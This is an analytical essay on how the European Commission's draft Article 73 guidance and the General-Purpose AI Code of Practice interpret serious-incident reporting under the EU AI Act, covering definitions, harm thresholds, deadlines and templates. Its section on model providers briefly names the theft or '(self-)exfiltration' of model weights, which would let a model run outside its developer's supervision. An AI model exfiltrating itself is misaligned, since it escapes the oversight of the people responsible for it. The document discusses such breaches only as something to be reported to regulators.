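# How the European Commission's guidance and the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice interpret serious-incident reporting

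## The two reporting duties and the texts that interpret them

The Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act) is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its rules take effect in stages until 2028. It requires certain companies to tell a regulator about serious incidents involving their AI, such as a death or irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. Article 73 applies this duty to providers of high-risk AI systems, and Article 55(1)(c) applies it to providers of the most capable general-purpose AI models. Both articles leave a good deal open, and companies have to look for the detail in draft guidance on Article 73 from the European Commission, the EU's executive, and in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary text for companies that make models.

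### Systems and models

In the Act's vocabulary, a model is the trained component that turns an input into an output. A system is something a person can put to use, typically a model with an interface around it. For example, ChatGPT is a system built on GPT models. *AI Act* (2025), a timeline by the European Parliament's research service last updated in October 2026, says that the law regulates systems according to the risks they pose and general-purpose models according to their capabilities.

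An AI system is high-risk if it serves as a safety component in certain regulated products (Annex I of the Act) or if its purpose falls within a list of sensitive uses (Annex III). The European Commission's *AI Act* overview page gives examples such as software that sorts CVs, scores exams or helps decide who gets a loan, and AI in robot-assisted surgery. The provider is the organisation that develops such a system, or has it developed, and places it on the market under its own name. Article 73 requires the provider to report serious incidents to the market surveillance authority (the national regulator) of the country where the incident occurred, within deadlines set in days.

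A general-purpose model has no single use to classify, so the Act classifies it by capability. It treats models above a certain level as carrying "systemic risk", and presumes that a model has reached that level once its training has used more than 10^25 floating-point operations, a measure of computation. Article 55(1)(c) requires providers of these models to "keep track of, document, and report, without undue delay" relevant information about serious incidents and possible corrective measures, but it sets no deadline in days. Providers report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, and "as appropriate" to national authorities.

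One event can trigger both duties. Suppose a software company builds a recruitment tool on another company's large model, and the tool is found to reject women across thousands of applications. As the provider of a high-risk system, the software company would report to the national regulator. If the fault lay in the model, its maker might also have to report to the AI Office. Neither report would replace the other, and each company would use a different text to interpret its duty.

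The Act also lacks a specific definition of a serious incident for AI models. Article 3(49) defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunctioning "of an AI ..." that leads to one of several listed harms. Article 55 uses the same term for models, which are not systems, without defining it. The only guidance in the Act itself is in Recital 115, part of the explanatory preamble, which says a provider should report when "the development or use of the model" causes a serious incident. Recitals do not create obligations, though courts use them to interpret the articles. Recital 115 suggests that the duty on model providers can cover training and testing, before anyone outside the company has used the model, whereas Article 73 concerns systems already on the EU market.

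### The Code of Practice

The Commission published the Code on 10 July 2025. Thirteen independent experts led the drafting, with input from more than a thousand companies, academics, civil society groups and others. The Code has three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, and only the last concerns models with systemic risk. Commitment 9 of that chapter sets specific deadlines for reporting serious incidents "without undue delay" and lists what a report should contain.

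Signing the Code is voluntary, but it gives a company a recognised way to show that it complies with Article 55. The Commission and the AI Board, a body of member-state representatives, confirmed on 1 August 2025 that the Code was adequate for that purpose. Signing also helps a model provider that faces a fine, because the Act requires the Commission to take account of commitments made under a code when it sets the fine.

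A signatory does not get a presumption of conformity, which means that the regulator starts from the position that the company complies. That legal benefit comes with following a harmonised European standard. When legislators amended the Act in 2026, they wrote in the preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, that codes of practice "have limited legal effect". A signatory that fully follows Commitment 9 is in a strong position, but the AI Office could still find that it breached Article 55. No harmonised standard yet gives model providers this presumption. According to the European Parliament's timeline, the Commission had not requested one by October 2026.

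The first list of signatories to the Code, in August 2025, included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, but that gives it the same incident-reporting commitments as the other signatories. Meta refused to sign, and its global affairs chief, Joel Kaplan, wrote in July 2025 that the Code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the Act. The large Chinese developers, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, were not on the list either.

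Meta refused to sign the Code but must still report serious incidents, because Article 55(1)(c) binds every provider of a model with systemic risk. A provider that neither adheres to a code nor complies with a harmonised standard must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Commission then assesses. In its July 2025 guidelines on model providers' obligations, the Commission suggested that such providers compare their own measures with those in a code, and warned that they might receive more requests for information. The Code therefore has some influence even on companies that rejected it, since the AI Office is likely to refer to Commitment 9 when it judges whether another arrangement is adequate. The Commission can no longer make the Code compulsory, because the 2026 amendments removed its power under the original Act to approve a code by implementing act and give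 it general validity across the EU.

### The draft guidance

Article 73 required the Commission to issue reporting guidance by 2 August 2025. The Commission missed that deadline. It published a draft with a reporting template on 26 September 2025 and opened a consultation.

The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* lists four purposes for incident reporting. Reporting should give regulators early warning of harmful patterns in high-risk systems. It should also make providers, and to some extent users, accountable for how the systems work. Finally, it should let authorities take corrective measures in time and build public trust by making high-risk AI more transparent.

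These purposes can conflict. A regulator concerned only with early warning would want reports of many small failures, including those that hurt nobody. The Commission instead reads the category of fundamental-rights infringements narrowly, arguing that authorities would otherwise receive many reports that call for no action. Trust looks like the weakest of the four purposes, because Article 73 sends reports to authorities and does not provide for publishing them. Any gain in public confidence would have to come indirectly, from people believing that someone competent reads the reports.

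The draft does not state its own legal force, but it is safe to treat it as non-binding, and not only because it is a draft. The European Commission's *The Commission publishes guidelines on AI system definition* (2025) describes a different set of AI Act guidelines as "not binding", and the Court of Justice has the final say on what EU law means. Such guidance still matters in practice, because a national regulator that departs from it will have to explain why, and a provider that followed it has a good defence.

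It is also unfinished. Several lists end with an ellipsis in square brackets where further examples should go. The passage on when a provider should communicate with notified bodies, the organisations that certify products, stops at "is considered relevant if:". The entry on the Commission's own role is a single line of notes.

The European Commission's draft guidance handles general-purpose models slightly awkwardly. Near the beginning, the Commission states that the guidance does not deal with the duty in Article 55(1)(c), but a later section has two paragraphs on that duty. There the Commission acknowledges that the Act defines "serious incident" only for AI systems, and it refers model providers to Commitment 9 of the Code and to its own guidelines on model providers' obligations. These paragraphs add no interpretation, but through them the Commission, in a text about Article 73, endorsed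 a document by outside experts as the place to look for the meaning of Article 55.

The same paragraphs announced a separate reporting template for model providers. The Commission published it on 4 November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models* (2025), and its fields follow the information Commitment 9 asks for.

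The consultation on the Article 73 draft ran for six weeks and closed on 7 November 2025. In *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025), the European Commission invited comments on the draft and specifically asked for examples of how Article 73 interacts with other reporting regimes. A single fault in a bank's AI could trigger a report under the EU's rules on digital resilience in finance, another under data protection law if personal data leaked, and a third under the AI Act. For some of these overlaps, the Act limits the Article 73 duty to infringements of fundamental rights. For others, the Commission only promises in the draft to specify the interplay "at a later point".

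### What applies in December 2026

The Article 73 guidance still appears to be a draft. The law firm Latham & Watkins expected a final version to apply from 2 August 2026. In its November 2025 proposal to amend the Act, the European Commission listed the guidance among the texts it was preparing, and it does not appear to have published a final version since.

Meanwhile the dates have moved. The table combines the original timetable with the 2026 amendments.

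| Date | Model providers (Article 55) | High-risk systems (Article 73) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duties begin, without fines | – |
| 2 August 2026 | AI Office can enforce | Article 73 formally begins to apply |
| 2 August 2027 | Models already on the market before August 2025 must comply | – |
| 2 December 2027 | – | Rules begin for Annex III uses, such as recruitment |
| 2 August 2028 | – | Rules begin for AI in Annex I products |
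| 2 August 2030 | – | Older systems intended for public authorities must comply |

On paper, Article 73 has applied since 2 August 2026, the general start date of the Act. In the amendments, legislators postponed Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which contain the rules on high-risk systems, because technical standards and national regulators were not ready. Article 73 is in Chapter IX, and the amendments neither changed it nor delayed it by name.

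In practice, Article 73 probably has nothing to apply to yet. It binds providers of high-risk systems, and the provision that makes a system high-risk, Article 6, is in Section 1 of Chapter III, which has been postponed. The amended Article 111(2) seems to lead to the same result even if a CV-sorting tool, for example, can already be identified as high-risk by reading Article 6. Apart from its outright prohibitions, the Act applies to high-risk systems that reach the market before the new start date only if their design changes significantly from that date onwards. A recruitment tool on sale today is such a system. This conclusion comes from reading the provisions together, and the Commission could in principle take another view. Deployers, the organisations that use these systems in their work, have their own duty to pass on news of serious incidents. That duty is in Section 3 of Chapter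 III, so the postponement expressly covers it.

According to the preamble, the grace period in Article 111(2) applies to a system's type and model, and new units of the same design can stay on sale without additional obligations. A hiring tool that launches in November 2027 and never changes significantly could therefore remain outside Article 73 for as long as it is sold, unless it is intended for use by public authorities.

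The amendments have also made parts of the draft guidance out of date. The draft applies Article 73 to machinery, but the European Union has since moved machinery to the group of products governed by their own sectoral laws, and has told the Commission to add equivalent reporting rules to the machinery regulation by August 2028. The draft also says that all providers should report to national authorities. Under a new Article 75(1a), many providers that build a high-risk system on their own general-purpose model will report to the AI Office instead, as will providers of high-risk systems inside the largest online platforms and search engines. The Commission will have to rewrite these passages if it finalises the guidance.

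None of this affects Article 55, which already applies in full. The AI Office gained its enforcement powers over model providers on 2 August 2026 (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026), and the Act allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Article 55 also has a grace period. Models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, according to EUbusiness, though the leading developers have released newer models since then. OpenAI has already used this channel, disclosing its July 2026 security incident to the AI Office, as Bastians and Herbosch (2026) report in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*.

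## What counts as a serious incident

Both reporting duties depend on the definition in Article 3(49) of the AI Act. An incident or malfunction counts as serious if it causes one of four harms, whether directly or indirectly:

- (a) someone's death, or serious harm to a person's health;
- (b) serious and irreversible disruption of the management or operation of critical infrastructure;
- (c) infringement of "obligations under Union law intended to protect fundamental rights";
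- (d) serious harm to the environment or to property.

Legislators did not change this wording in 2026, as Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. Much of it is vague, and the law firm DLA Piper (2025) reported broad industry criticism of terms that the Act leaves undefined or barely describes. In its draft guidance, the Commission mainly tries to clarify these terms for high-risk systems.

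### Incidents, malfunctions and causes

The Act does not define "incident", so the European Commission draws on how other EU laws use the word and interprets it as an unplanned deviation in how a system performs. It takes "malfunction" to mean a failure to work as intended or to reach the performance that the provider stated in the technical documentation. The Commission advises against strictly separating the two, and its examples of both include misclassifications, significant drops in accuracy, temporary downtime and unexpected behaviour. A provider has to report such faults only if they lead to one of the four harms.

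The term "unplanned deviation" is hard to apply when a system causes harm while working exactly as designed. Suppose a lender orders a scoring model that uses postcodes, and the model rejects most applicants from minority neighbourhoods. The software has not deviated from anyone's plan. Yet the Commission lists a nearly identical case as a serious incident, so it presumably treats the unplanned effect as the deviation. The Commission should make this explicit in the final guidance, because a provider could otherwise argue that a discriminatory design is not an incident.

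The incident must also cause the harm. The Commission uses a but-for test, which is met if the harm in its concrete form would probably not have occurred without the incident. The draft wording combines two standards, "reasonably likely" and "more probable", which can give different answers. A one-in-three chance that a system caused a death might meet the first standard but would not meet the second.

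An AI system can cause a serious incident indirectly, through a human decision based on its output. In the Commission's examples, a system misreads a medical scan and a doctor relying on it chooses the wrong treatment, or a credit-scoring system wrongly flags someone as unreliable and a lender refuses the loan. The fact that the doctor or lender made the final decision does not exempt the provider from reporting. Such an exemption would have greatly weakened the duty, since many high-risk systems advise people rather than act on their own.

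The Association for Financial Markets in Europe (AFME), which represents banks and other financial firms, said in its *Consultation Response Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) that combining "likely" and "indirect" causation is confusing without quantitative criteria. The complaint is fair, but numerical criteria would be hard to apply because nobody can put a reliable percentage on why a doctor chose a treatment.

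The Commission limits the chain of causes in one respect, by excluding harm that results from wrong, unexpected use or from users' unexpected errors. Harm from use for the system's intended purpose or from "reasonably foreseeable misuse" is included. If a clinic runs children's scans through a tool that its maker sells for adults, whether any resulting harm counts depends on whether the maker should have foreseen that use.

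Cases in which a doctor misreads a confusing screen are harder to classify. The EU's medical-device regulation expressly includes use errors caused by a device's ergonomic features in its definition of an incident. The Commission quotes that definition in a footnote without adopting it, so a provider might try to blame the user for a mistake that its own interface made more likely. The better reading is that such a mistake is foreseeable and therefore reportable.

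### How serious the harm must be

The Commission bases its definition of serious harm to health on EU guidance for reporting problems with medical devices. Serious harm includes a life-threatening illness or injury, temporary or permanent impairment of a body function, a hospital stay, and medical treatment to prevent a life-threatening condition or an impairment. It also includes chronic disease, harm to a foetus and serious psychological disease, meaning one that impairs significant life activities such as day-to-day functioning. This threshold is fairly low, so a patient who spends a night in hospital because an AI system ranked their case as low-risk has suffered serious harm, even if they recover fully within a week.

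The threshold for infrastructure is much higher, because the disruption must be both serious and irreversible. Critical infrastructure means the assets, facilities, networks and systems necessary for an essential service. A disruption is serious if, for example, it threatens lives, destroys key infrastructure or disrupts "social and economic activities". Almost any large outage would meet that last test, so irreversibility does most of the filtering. The Commission's examples of irreversible disruption are severe:

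- physical infrastructure that someone has to rebuild;
- patient or financial records that nobody can reliably reconstruct;
- a power substation that takes years to replace;
- the loss of a satellite.

A faulty grid-control system could therefore black out a country for two days without causing a serious incident under this heading, if the power came back and the outage did no permanent damage. Any deaths would still count under (a). The Commission cannot soften this requirement, because the Act itself says the disruption must be both serious and irreversible. It can only give guidance on uncertain cases, and it advises a provider that does not yet know whether the damage is permanent to file an initial report. AFME agreed with the examples of both serious and irreversible disruption, as might be expected, since few bank outages would qualify.

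The property test contains the draft's only numerical threshold for harm. Damage is serious if it leaves the property unusable for its intended purpose. The repair cost and the loss of value "are not decisive", but should in any case exceed 5% of the purchase price. Damage above 5% therefore does not automatically count. Suppose the AI safety component of a lift fails and the lift scratches a €40,000 piano. A €3,000 repair is 7.5% of the price, but the piano still plays, so the damage is probably not serious. The Commission also considers cultural significance, the effect on people's livelihoods, permanence and knock-on damage.

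Measuring damage against purchase price gives odd results. Damage of €400,000 to a factory bought for €10 million is only 4%, below the 5% mark, even if it stops production for months, while a €1,600 repair to a house bought for €30,000 decades ago would pass it. The Commission does not address purely financial losses, and a test based on usability and purchase price suits physical objects best.

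For environmental damage, the Commission refers to existing EU directives on environmental liability and environmental crime rather than setting a numerical threshold. It also lists factors such as the original condition of the area and the extent, duration and reversibility of the damage, so damage can be serious even if the environment eventually recovers.

### Fundamental rights and the "large scale" test

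The word "serious" appears in (a), (b) and (d) but not in (c). Read literally, (c) would cover any breach of an EU rule that protects fundamental rights, including a small data-protection lapse that affects one person. The European Commission would instead have providers report only infringements that "significantly interfere with Charter-protected rights on a large scale" (the Charter is the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights).

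The Commission argues that an infringement that is not serious should not qualify, because Article 73 requires reports of *serious* incidents and because authorities could be overloaded with reports. The literal reading also has a strange result that the Commission does not mention. A trivial privacy breach would be a serious incident, while a two-day national blackout might not be.

The first argument is weak. "Serious incident" is a defined term, so its meaning comes from the definition, and using the label to narrow that definition is circular. The legislators wrote "serious" into the other harms and could have written it into (c). They may have thought that infringing fundamental rights is serious by nature.

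The second argument justifies a filter, but not necessarily a scale requirement. The word "significantly" would already exclude trivial breaches. The scale requirement also excludes grave violations that affect one person, such as a wrongful arrest after a biometric system misidentifies someone. It is hard to see why a week in jail should matter less than a broken arm, which a provider would have to report under (a) even if only one person were hurt.

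Article 73's deadlines give the critics some further support. The deadline is shorter for a widespread infringement, a breach of EU law that harms people's collective interests across several member states. This makes most sense if providers must report smaller infringements too, although it could also make sense if they had to report only large ones, since a large infringement within one country would still get the ordinary deadline.

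Industry groups wanted to limit which incidents count as serious, but with clearer terms. The software industry group BSA (2025) asked for a proportionate definition of a serious incident. Two days later, it said in a statement that reporting should focus on "genuinely serious harms", including cases that "seriously infringe fundamental rights". AFME objected that the missing word "serious" creates ambiguity, and asked for objective criteria for "large scale", with the 5% property threshold as a model. It also pointed out that other parts of the draft seem to include single incidents.

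One of the Commission's loan examples could easily mislead readers about what must be reported. To illustrate indirect causation, the Commission describes a person who was refused a loan because a credit-scoring system wrongly flagged them. This establishes a cause, but a serious incident also requires one of the four harms. A refused loan is neither an injury nor damage to property, so only (c) could apply. A mistake about one applicant's income may not infringe any obligation that protects fundamental rights, and even if it does, the infringement is not large-scale. The provider would therefore not have to report it.

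Suppose the system excludes everyone in a particular neighbourhood. The Commission lists this case among its large-scale infringements, so the provider should report it. But the draft sets no minimum number of people affected, and a neighbourhood might have ten loan applicants a year or ten thousand. The Commission's examples all involve repeated mistreatment of a group, which suggests that "large scale" means something closer to "systematic". That would be a more sensible test than a headcount, and the final guidance could use that word.

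AFME submitted a case that falls between these two, in which a faulty data feed leaves a bank with incomplete records for clients in one geographic area and its system repeatedly misjudges their credit risk. AFME thought this could violate fundamental rights. Whether it does would depend largely on who lives in the area. In a similar example, the Commission specifies that the rejected applicants come from "predominantly minority neighbourhoods", and the Charter's ban on discrimination names ethnic origin but not place of residence.

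One refused loan may be the first visible sign of a fault that affects a whole neighbourhood. A provider that receives a complaint would need to check who else the system rejected before deciding that the problem was too small to report.

### How the OECD's definitions compare

The Commission wants incident reporting under the Act to align "wherever possible" with the OECD's work. The OECD paper *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) proposes definitions based on harm. An AI incident is an event in which the development, use or malfunction of AI systems directly or indirectly leads to harm, such as an injury. A serious AI incident involves graver harm, such as a death. An AI hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to an AI incident.

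| Element | AI Act, as the Commission's draft interprets it | OECD's serious AI incident |
|---|---|---|
| Event | Incident or malfunctioning of an AI system | Development, use or malfunction of one or more AI systems |
| Misuse | Only if reasonably foreseeable | Any misuse, deliberate or not |
| Health | Death or serious harm to a person | The same, and serious harm to groups |
| Infrastructure | Serious and irreversible disruption | The same |
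| Rights | Significant, large-scale interference with Charter rights | Serious violation of human rights, or serious breach of laws protecting fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights |
| Other harm | Serious harm to property or the environment | The same, and serious harm to communities |

The definitions are so similar because Perset and Aranda aligned the OECD's definition of a serious AI incident with the text of the Act that the European Parliament adopted in March 2024. They reprinted that text in an annex. Irina Orssich, a Commission official, co-chaired the OECD's expert group. The Commission is now aligning its guidance with the OECD definition, which derives from EU law.

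The OECD's definition is still broader in several ways. It covers development, so training a model on proprietary material could be an AI incident if it infringes copyright. Harm to property includes financial losses and damage to an organisation's reputation. Harm to communities can include harm to democratic processes, which the Act does not list. The Commission names the functioning of democratic institutions in its draft as a collective interest that a widespread infringement can harm, but the infringement must first qualify as a serious incident on other grounds.

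The gap on labour and intellectual property is probably smaller than the wording suggests. The EU Charter protects both intellectual property and fair working conditions, so breaches of labour or copyright law could fall under (c), although the large-scale test would exclude most individual cases.

The OECD's position on rights violations in general is between the Act's literal text and the Commission's reading. The OECD requires a "serious" violation, which supports the Commission's view that some threshold is reasonable. But it does not require the violation to be large in scale, so one grave violation is enough. If the Commission replaced "on a large scale" with "serious", it would move closer to the OECD's position and to BSA's request, and the wrongful arrest would be reportable again.

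Alignment with the OECD has little legal effect, because guidance cannot add new harms to Article 3(49). The Commission can follow the OECD only where the Act leaves room for interpretation, and it chose narrower readings on misuse and the scale of rights infringements. The shared vocabulary should still help researchers combine data, since nearly every serious incident under the Act would also be an AI incident for the OECD. National totals may not be comparable, though, because Perset and Aranda let each jurisdiction set its own threshold for seriousness.

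The widest gap concerns events that harm nobody. If an AI system ranks a heart-attack patient as low-risk and a nurse notices in time, the OECD would call this a near miss, a type of AI hazard, but Article 73 does not require a report. The EU's cybersecurity directive, NIS2, does cover incidents that are "capable of causing" severe operational disruption, and EU law also requires operators of critical infrastructure to report events that could significantly disrupt essential services. Legislators could have written a similar rule for AI, which would have helped an early-warning system.

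### What changes for models

Article 3(49) defines serious incidents for AI systems, so the definition needs some adaptation before it can apply to model providers. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) does not adapt it. The glossary of its Safety and Security chapter has no entry for "serious incident". Under the Code, the Act's definitions apply instead and prevail over any competing interpretation. Taken literally, this applies a definition about systems to a chapter that concerns only models.

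Eight days later, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) supplied the missing step by replacing "AI system" with "general-purpose AI model" in the definition of a serious incident and keeping the four harms. The guidelines do not bind providers, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them, and signatories agreed to interpret the chapter in line with the AI Office's guidance.

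Signatories commit to reporting serious incidents along a model's entire lifecycle. In its guidelines, the Commission considers this lifecycle to start with the large pre-training run that builds the model's general capabilities. This fits the suggestion in Recital 115 that incidents during training and internal testing can count, as they can for the OECD. However, the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models in research or development before they reach the market, so a provider might argue that the duty does not cover a model it never releases.

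Signatories must also report serious cybersecurity breaches, which Article 3(49) does not list. These include the theft or "(self-)exfiltration" of model weights, the numerical values a model learns in training. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model without its developer's supervision. Samwald and colleagues define exfiltration as access to or transfer of weights or related assets from secure storage, by the model itself or by an unauthorised actor. Unauthorised access to the weights would therefore count even if the intruder failed to copy them and nobody was injured.

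The AI Office justifies this addition by linking such breaches to a provider's duties to manage systemic risk and secure its model. A provider could object that the list in Article 3(49) is closed and that the Code gives the Act's definition priority. The AI Office could reply that the Act defines "serious incident" only for systems, which leaves room to interpret the term for models. The reply seems stronger, because the AI Office could hardly supervise the duty to secure a model unless providers reported thefts.

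The two texts differ over attacks on third parties. The European Commission's guidelines refer to breaches "related to the model or its physical infrastructure", which suggests attacks on the provider's own model and servers. The Code applies when the involvement of a signatory's model led to a serious breach, regardless of whose computers were breached. If a criminal used a model to break into a hospital's network, the case would fall more clearly under the Code than under the guidelines.

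The Code specifies that harm to health can be "mental and/or physical". The Commission's draft guidance on Article 73 also covers mental health, but its example is a serious psychological disease. The Code requires only serious harm, so an acute mental crisis without a diagnosis could qualify more easily under the Code.

The Code also lacks two of the Article 73 draft's limits on what must be reported. It has no exclusion for unexpected use, and reports must describe any circumvention of safety measures, so signatories should evidently report harm from deliberate misuse. It also doesn't require infringements of fundamental rights to be large-scale. AFME gave the example of a recruitment tool that starts rejecting members of a particular group after an update to its underlying general-purpose model. On the wording alone, the model's provider might have to report the first few rejections, while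 the recruitment company could wait until the problem was large-scale. This difference is probably unintended. Signatories agreed to interpret the chapter with a focus on systemic risk, which gives the AI Office a reason not to demand reports of isolated cases.

Samwald and colleagues define a near miss as a situation in which a serious incident could have materialised but did not. A near miss alone does not trigger a report, but when signatories report a serious incident, they include data on near misses if the data form part of a pattern reasonably connected to the incident.

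Near misses matter more inside the company, where signatories must consider them when identifying systemic risks. A near miss that suggests an unacceptable risk, even if it involved a similar model, is also a reason to reassess the company's safety framework, the document that sets out how it manages systemic risks. If the company then changes the framework, it must give the AI Office the new version within five business days and explain the change. The AI Office may learn of a near miss this way, but only if the near miss led the company to change its framework.

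## Who must report, to whom and how fast

### Providers of high-risk systems

A provider reports to the market surveillance authority of each member state where the incident occurred. If it does not know the exact location, the European Commission would have it use the deployer's place of business. This works for cloud software, whose provider may know only which company holds the licence, but the report could go to the wrong country. For example, if a bank in Dublin uses a system on customers in Lisbon, an incident in Portugal could be reported to the Irish authority.

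The normal deadline is 15 days. It drops to 10 days if someone has died, and to two days for a widespread infringement or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. These are outer limits. Under Article 73(2), the provider must report immediately once it has established a causal link between its system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. The Commission omits this requirement from its summary of the deadlines, so a company that read only the draft guidance could wrongly assume it may always take 15 days.

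The reporting period starts when the provider becomes aware of the serious incident. The reporting template, the European Commission's *Incident Report for Serious Incidents under the AI Act (High-risk AI systems)* (2025), has one field for when the provider detected the incident and another for the "Manufacturer awareness date of reportability". The two dates could be weeks apart if a hospital's complaint sits in a support queue before a lawyer reads it. The Commission does not explain which date counts. Using the earlier date is safer for the provider, and it would be odd if a slow internal review extended the deadline.

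A provider that does not yet have all the facts can file an incomplete initial report. The template makes this fairly easy because the provider can later close the file as a "non-reportable incident" if it gives reasons. The form also states that submitting it does not imply a conclusion that the system failed or caused the incident.

The provider must then investigate without delay, assess the risk and take corrective action. Until it has informed the authorities, it may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. The Commission's examples of such changes include updating software, overwriting training data, disabling monitoring tools and modifying log files. An engineer's first instinct is to patch a faulty system, and the rule covers such patches. The provider does not need permission, however, so a short message to the authority beforehand describing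 the planned fix should be enough.

The Commission expects providers to communicate and react "within reasonable time, but not later than 24 hours" during the investigation. This presumably means a first response, because a root-cause analysis is unlikely to be finished in a day. The final guidance should make that clear.

The authority has seven days from receiving the notification to take appropriate measures, which under EU market surveillance law can include a recall. It may have to decide based on an incomplete report. If the incident concerns fundamental rights, the authority must also inform the national bodies that protect them. National authorities must immediately notify the Commission of every serious incident, even if they took no action.

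Most providers that build a high-risk system on their own general-purpose model will report to the AI Office instead. The exceptions in the amending text from the Council of the EU (2026) include AI in regulated products, critical infrastructure and the administration of justice. The same deadlines apply, but the AI Office passes the information to the authority in the provider's home country, which may not be where the harm occurred.

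### Deployers

A deployer that has identified a serious incident must immediately inform the provider, then the importer or distributor and the relevant authorities. The Commission interprets "immediately" as within 24 hours. A hospital using an AI system would therefore have one day to notify the regulator of an injury, while the provider could have up to 15 days. The Commission doesn't prescribe what the hospital's notice must contain, so it can be much less detailed than the provider's report.

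If the deployer cannot reach the provider, it takes on the provider's duties under Article 73. The Commission would consider the provider unreachable after 24 hours without an answer. This can leave no time to report the most urgent incidents, which are due within two days. Suppose a deployer discovers such an incident at 9 a.m. on Monday, informs the provider at 9 a.m. on Tuesday and has heard nothing by 9 a.m. on Wednesday. It takes over the duty to report just as the two days run out. The Commission could solve this by accepting the deployer's own notice to the authority as the initial report.

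Deployers should arguably carry more of the reporting duty, because they usually see the harm first. A company that sells triage software, for example, depends on the hospital to learn which patients deteriorated in the waiting room. Other EU laws also require the organisation that runs a service to report incidents, as the cybersecurity rules do for an electricity operator.

The main argument against requiring deployers to report is that they lack the necessary information. A complete Article 73 report covers root causes and whether the provider's risk assessment is still adequate, and a school using exam-scoring software could not determine either. If 500 schools used the same faulty software, the authority might also receive 500 reports of one defect, although these would show how far the problem had spread.

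There is little experience to settle the argument. According to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), only China and the EU had adopted mandatory incident reporting for general-purpose AI by July 2025, and nobody had comprehensively analysed which institutional designs suit which circumstances. The European Commission's *Targeted stakeholder consultation on the Commissions guidance on incident reporting* has five sections, which cover definitions, practical examples, the template and, in two sections, overlap with other laws. No section is dedicated to the division of duties or to deadlines.

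The current division of duties seems about right, with the deployer giving quick notice and the provider investigating fully. Its weak point is detection, because the 24 hours start only when a deployer has *identified* a serious incident, and an employer that never compares rejection rates between groups may never identify one. Clearer instructions from providers on what deployers should monitor might help, but longer reporting duties would not.

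### Model providers under the Code

A signatory reports serious incidents to the AI Office and, "as applicable", to national authorities. Several companies may stand between a signatory and the person harmed, so Measure 9.1 of the Code commits signatories to searching for incidents in police and media reports, social media posts, research papers and incident databases. Signatories also tell downstream companies, users and other third parties about direct channels, "if available", for reporting incidents to the signatory or the regulator.

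The Code creates no new duty for downstream companies and users. A software company that builds on the model must still comply with Article 73 if its product is high-risk, but it can ignore the model provider's reporting form. The Code could hardly bind these companies, since they have not signed it. A signatory that wants prompt notice of incidents from its business customers would have to require it by contract.

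The deadlines in Measure 9.3 mostly match those in Article 73:

| | Article 73 | The Code |
|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
| Widespread infringement | 2 days | No separate category |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | No separate category | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment | 15 days | 15 days |
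| Other infringements of fundamental-rights obligations | 15 days | 15 days |
| Clock starts when | The provider becomes aware of the serious incident | The signatory becomes aware of its model's involvement |
| Updates | No fixed interval | At least every four weeks until resolved |
| Final report | No fixed deadline | Within 60 days of resolution |
| Keeping records | No period in Article 73 | At least five years |

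The reporting deadline runs from when a provider learns that its own model was involved, which may be long after the incident becomes public. Suppose a newspaper reports that a man died after following a chatbot's medical advice, but does not name the chatbot. The model's provider may read the article, but its 10 days start only when it learns that its model was involved, perhaps weeks later from the family's lawyer. Suspecting "with reasonable likelihood" that the model caused the death is enough, so the provider does not need proof. The Code lets signatories miss a deadline "in exceptional circumstances" but does not define them.

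A signatory must submit its final report within 60 days after the incident is "resolved", meaning that the signatory has adopted corrective measures to rectify the harm, if possible, and to assess and mitigate related systemic risks. This gives the signatory a good deal of control over the deadline, and if it never resolves the incident, the final report never falls due. Until the incident is resolved, however, it must send the AI Office an update every four weeks, which should discourage stalling.

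Commitment 9 has no equivalent of the rule against altering a system before informing the authorities, so a signatory can patch its model at once. Samwald and colleagues instead rely on record-keeping to preserve evidence. They note that relevant information is often dispersed and may be lost or overwritten by the time a company learns of an incident, so signatories have to track and document it beforehand. Signatories must keep each record for five years from the date of the record or the incident, whichever is later.

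### What a report contains

Under Measure 9.2, a signatory's initial report gives the dates, the harm and its victims, the chain of events, the model, the available evidence of its involvement, the signatory's response and any action the signatory recommends to the authorities. The root-cause analysis can follow, describing the outputs that led to the incident, the inputs behind them and any failure or circumvention of safeguards. Later reports also include related patterns found through monitoring, such as data on near misses. If the signatory lacks some of this information, it has to record the gap.

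The Commission's template for model providers follows this list. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, by the law firm act legal, remarks that one would expect a field showing whether a report is initial, intermediate or final. The Article 73 template does have such a field, and one for the expected date of the next report.

The Article 73 template looks like a form for reporting faulty products, with fields for a serial number, a batch number and a firmware version. The "Model" field is next to the catalogue number and evidently means a product model. No field identifies the general-purpose model underneath the system, which is a serious flaw in a form meant to provide early warning. A national authority could receive ten reports about ten hiring tools without noticing that they all run on the same general-purpose model.

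Two smaller gaps affect discrimination cases. The form has a field for the number of "users affected", but rejected job applicants are not users of a hiring tool. The form also has no box for a widespread infringement, although such an infringement triggers the shortest deadline. The provider would have to tick the box for fundamental rights and explain the rest in the free text.

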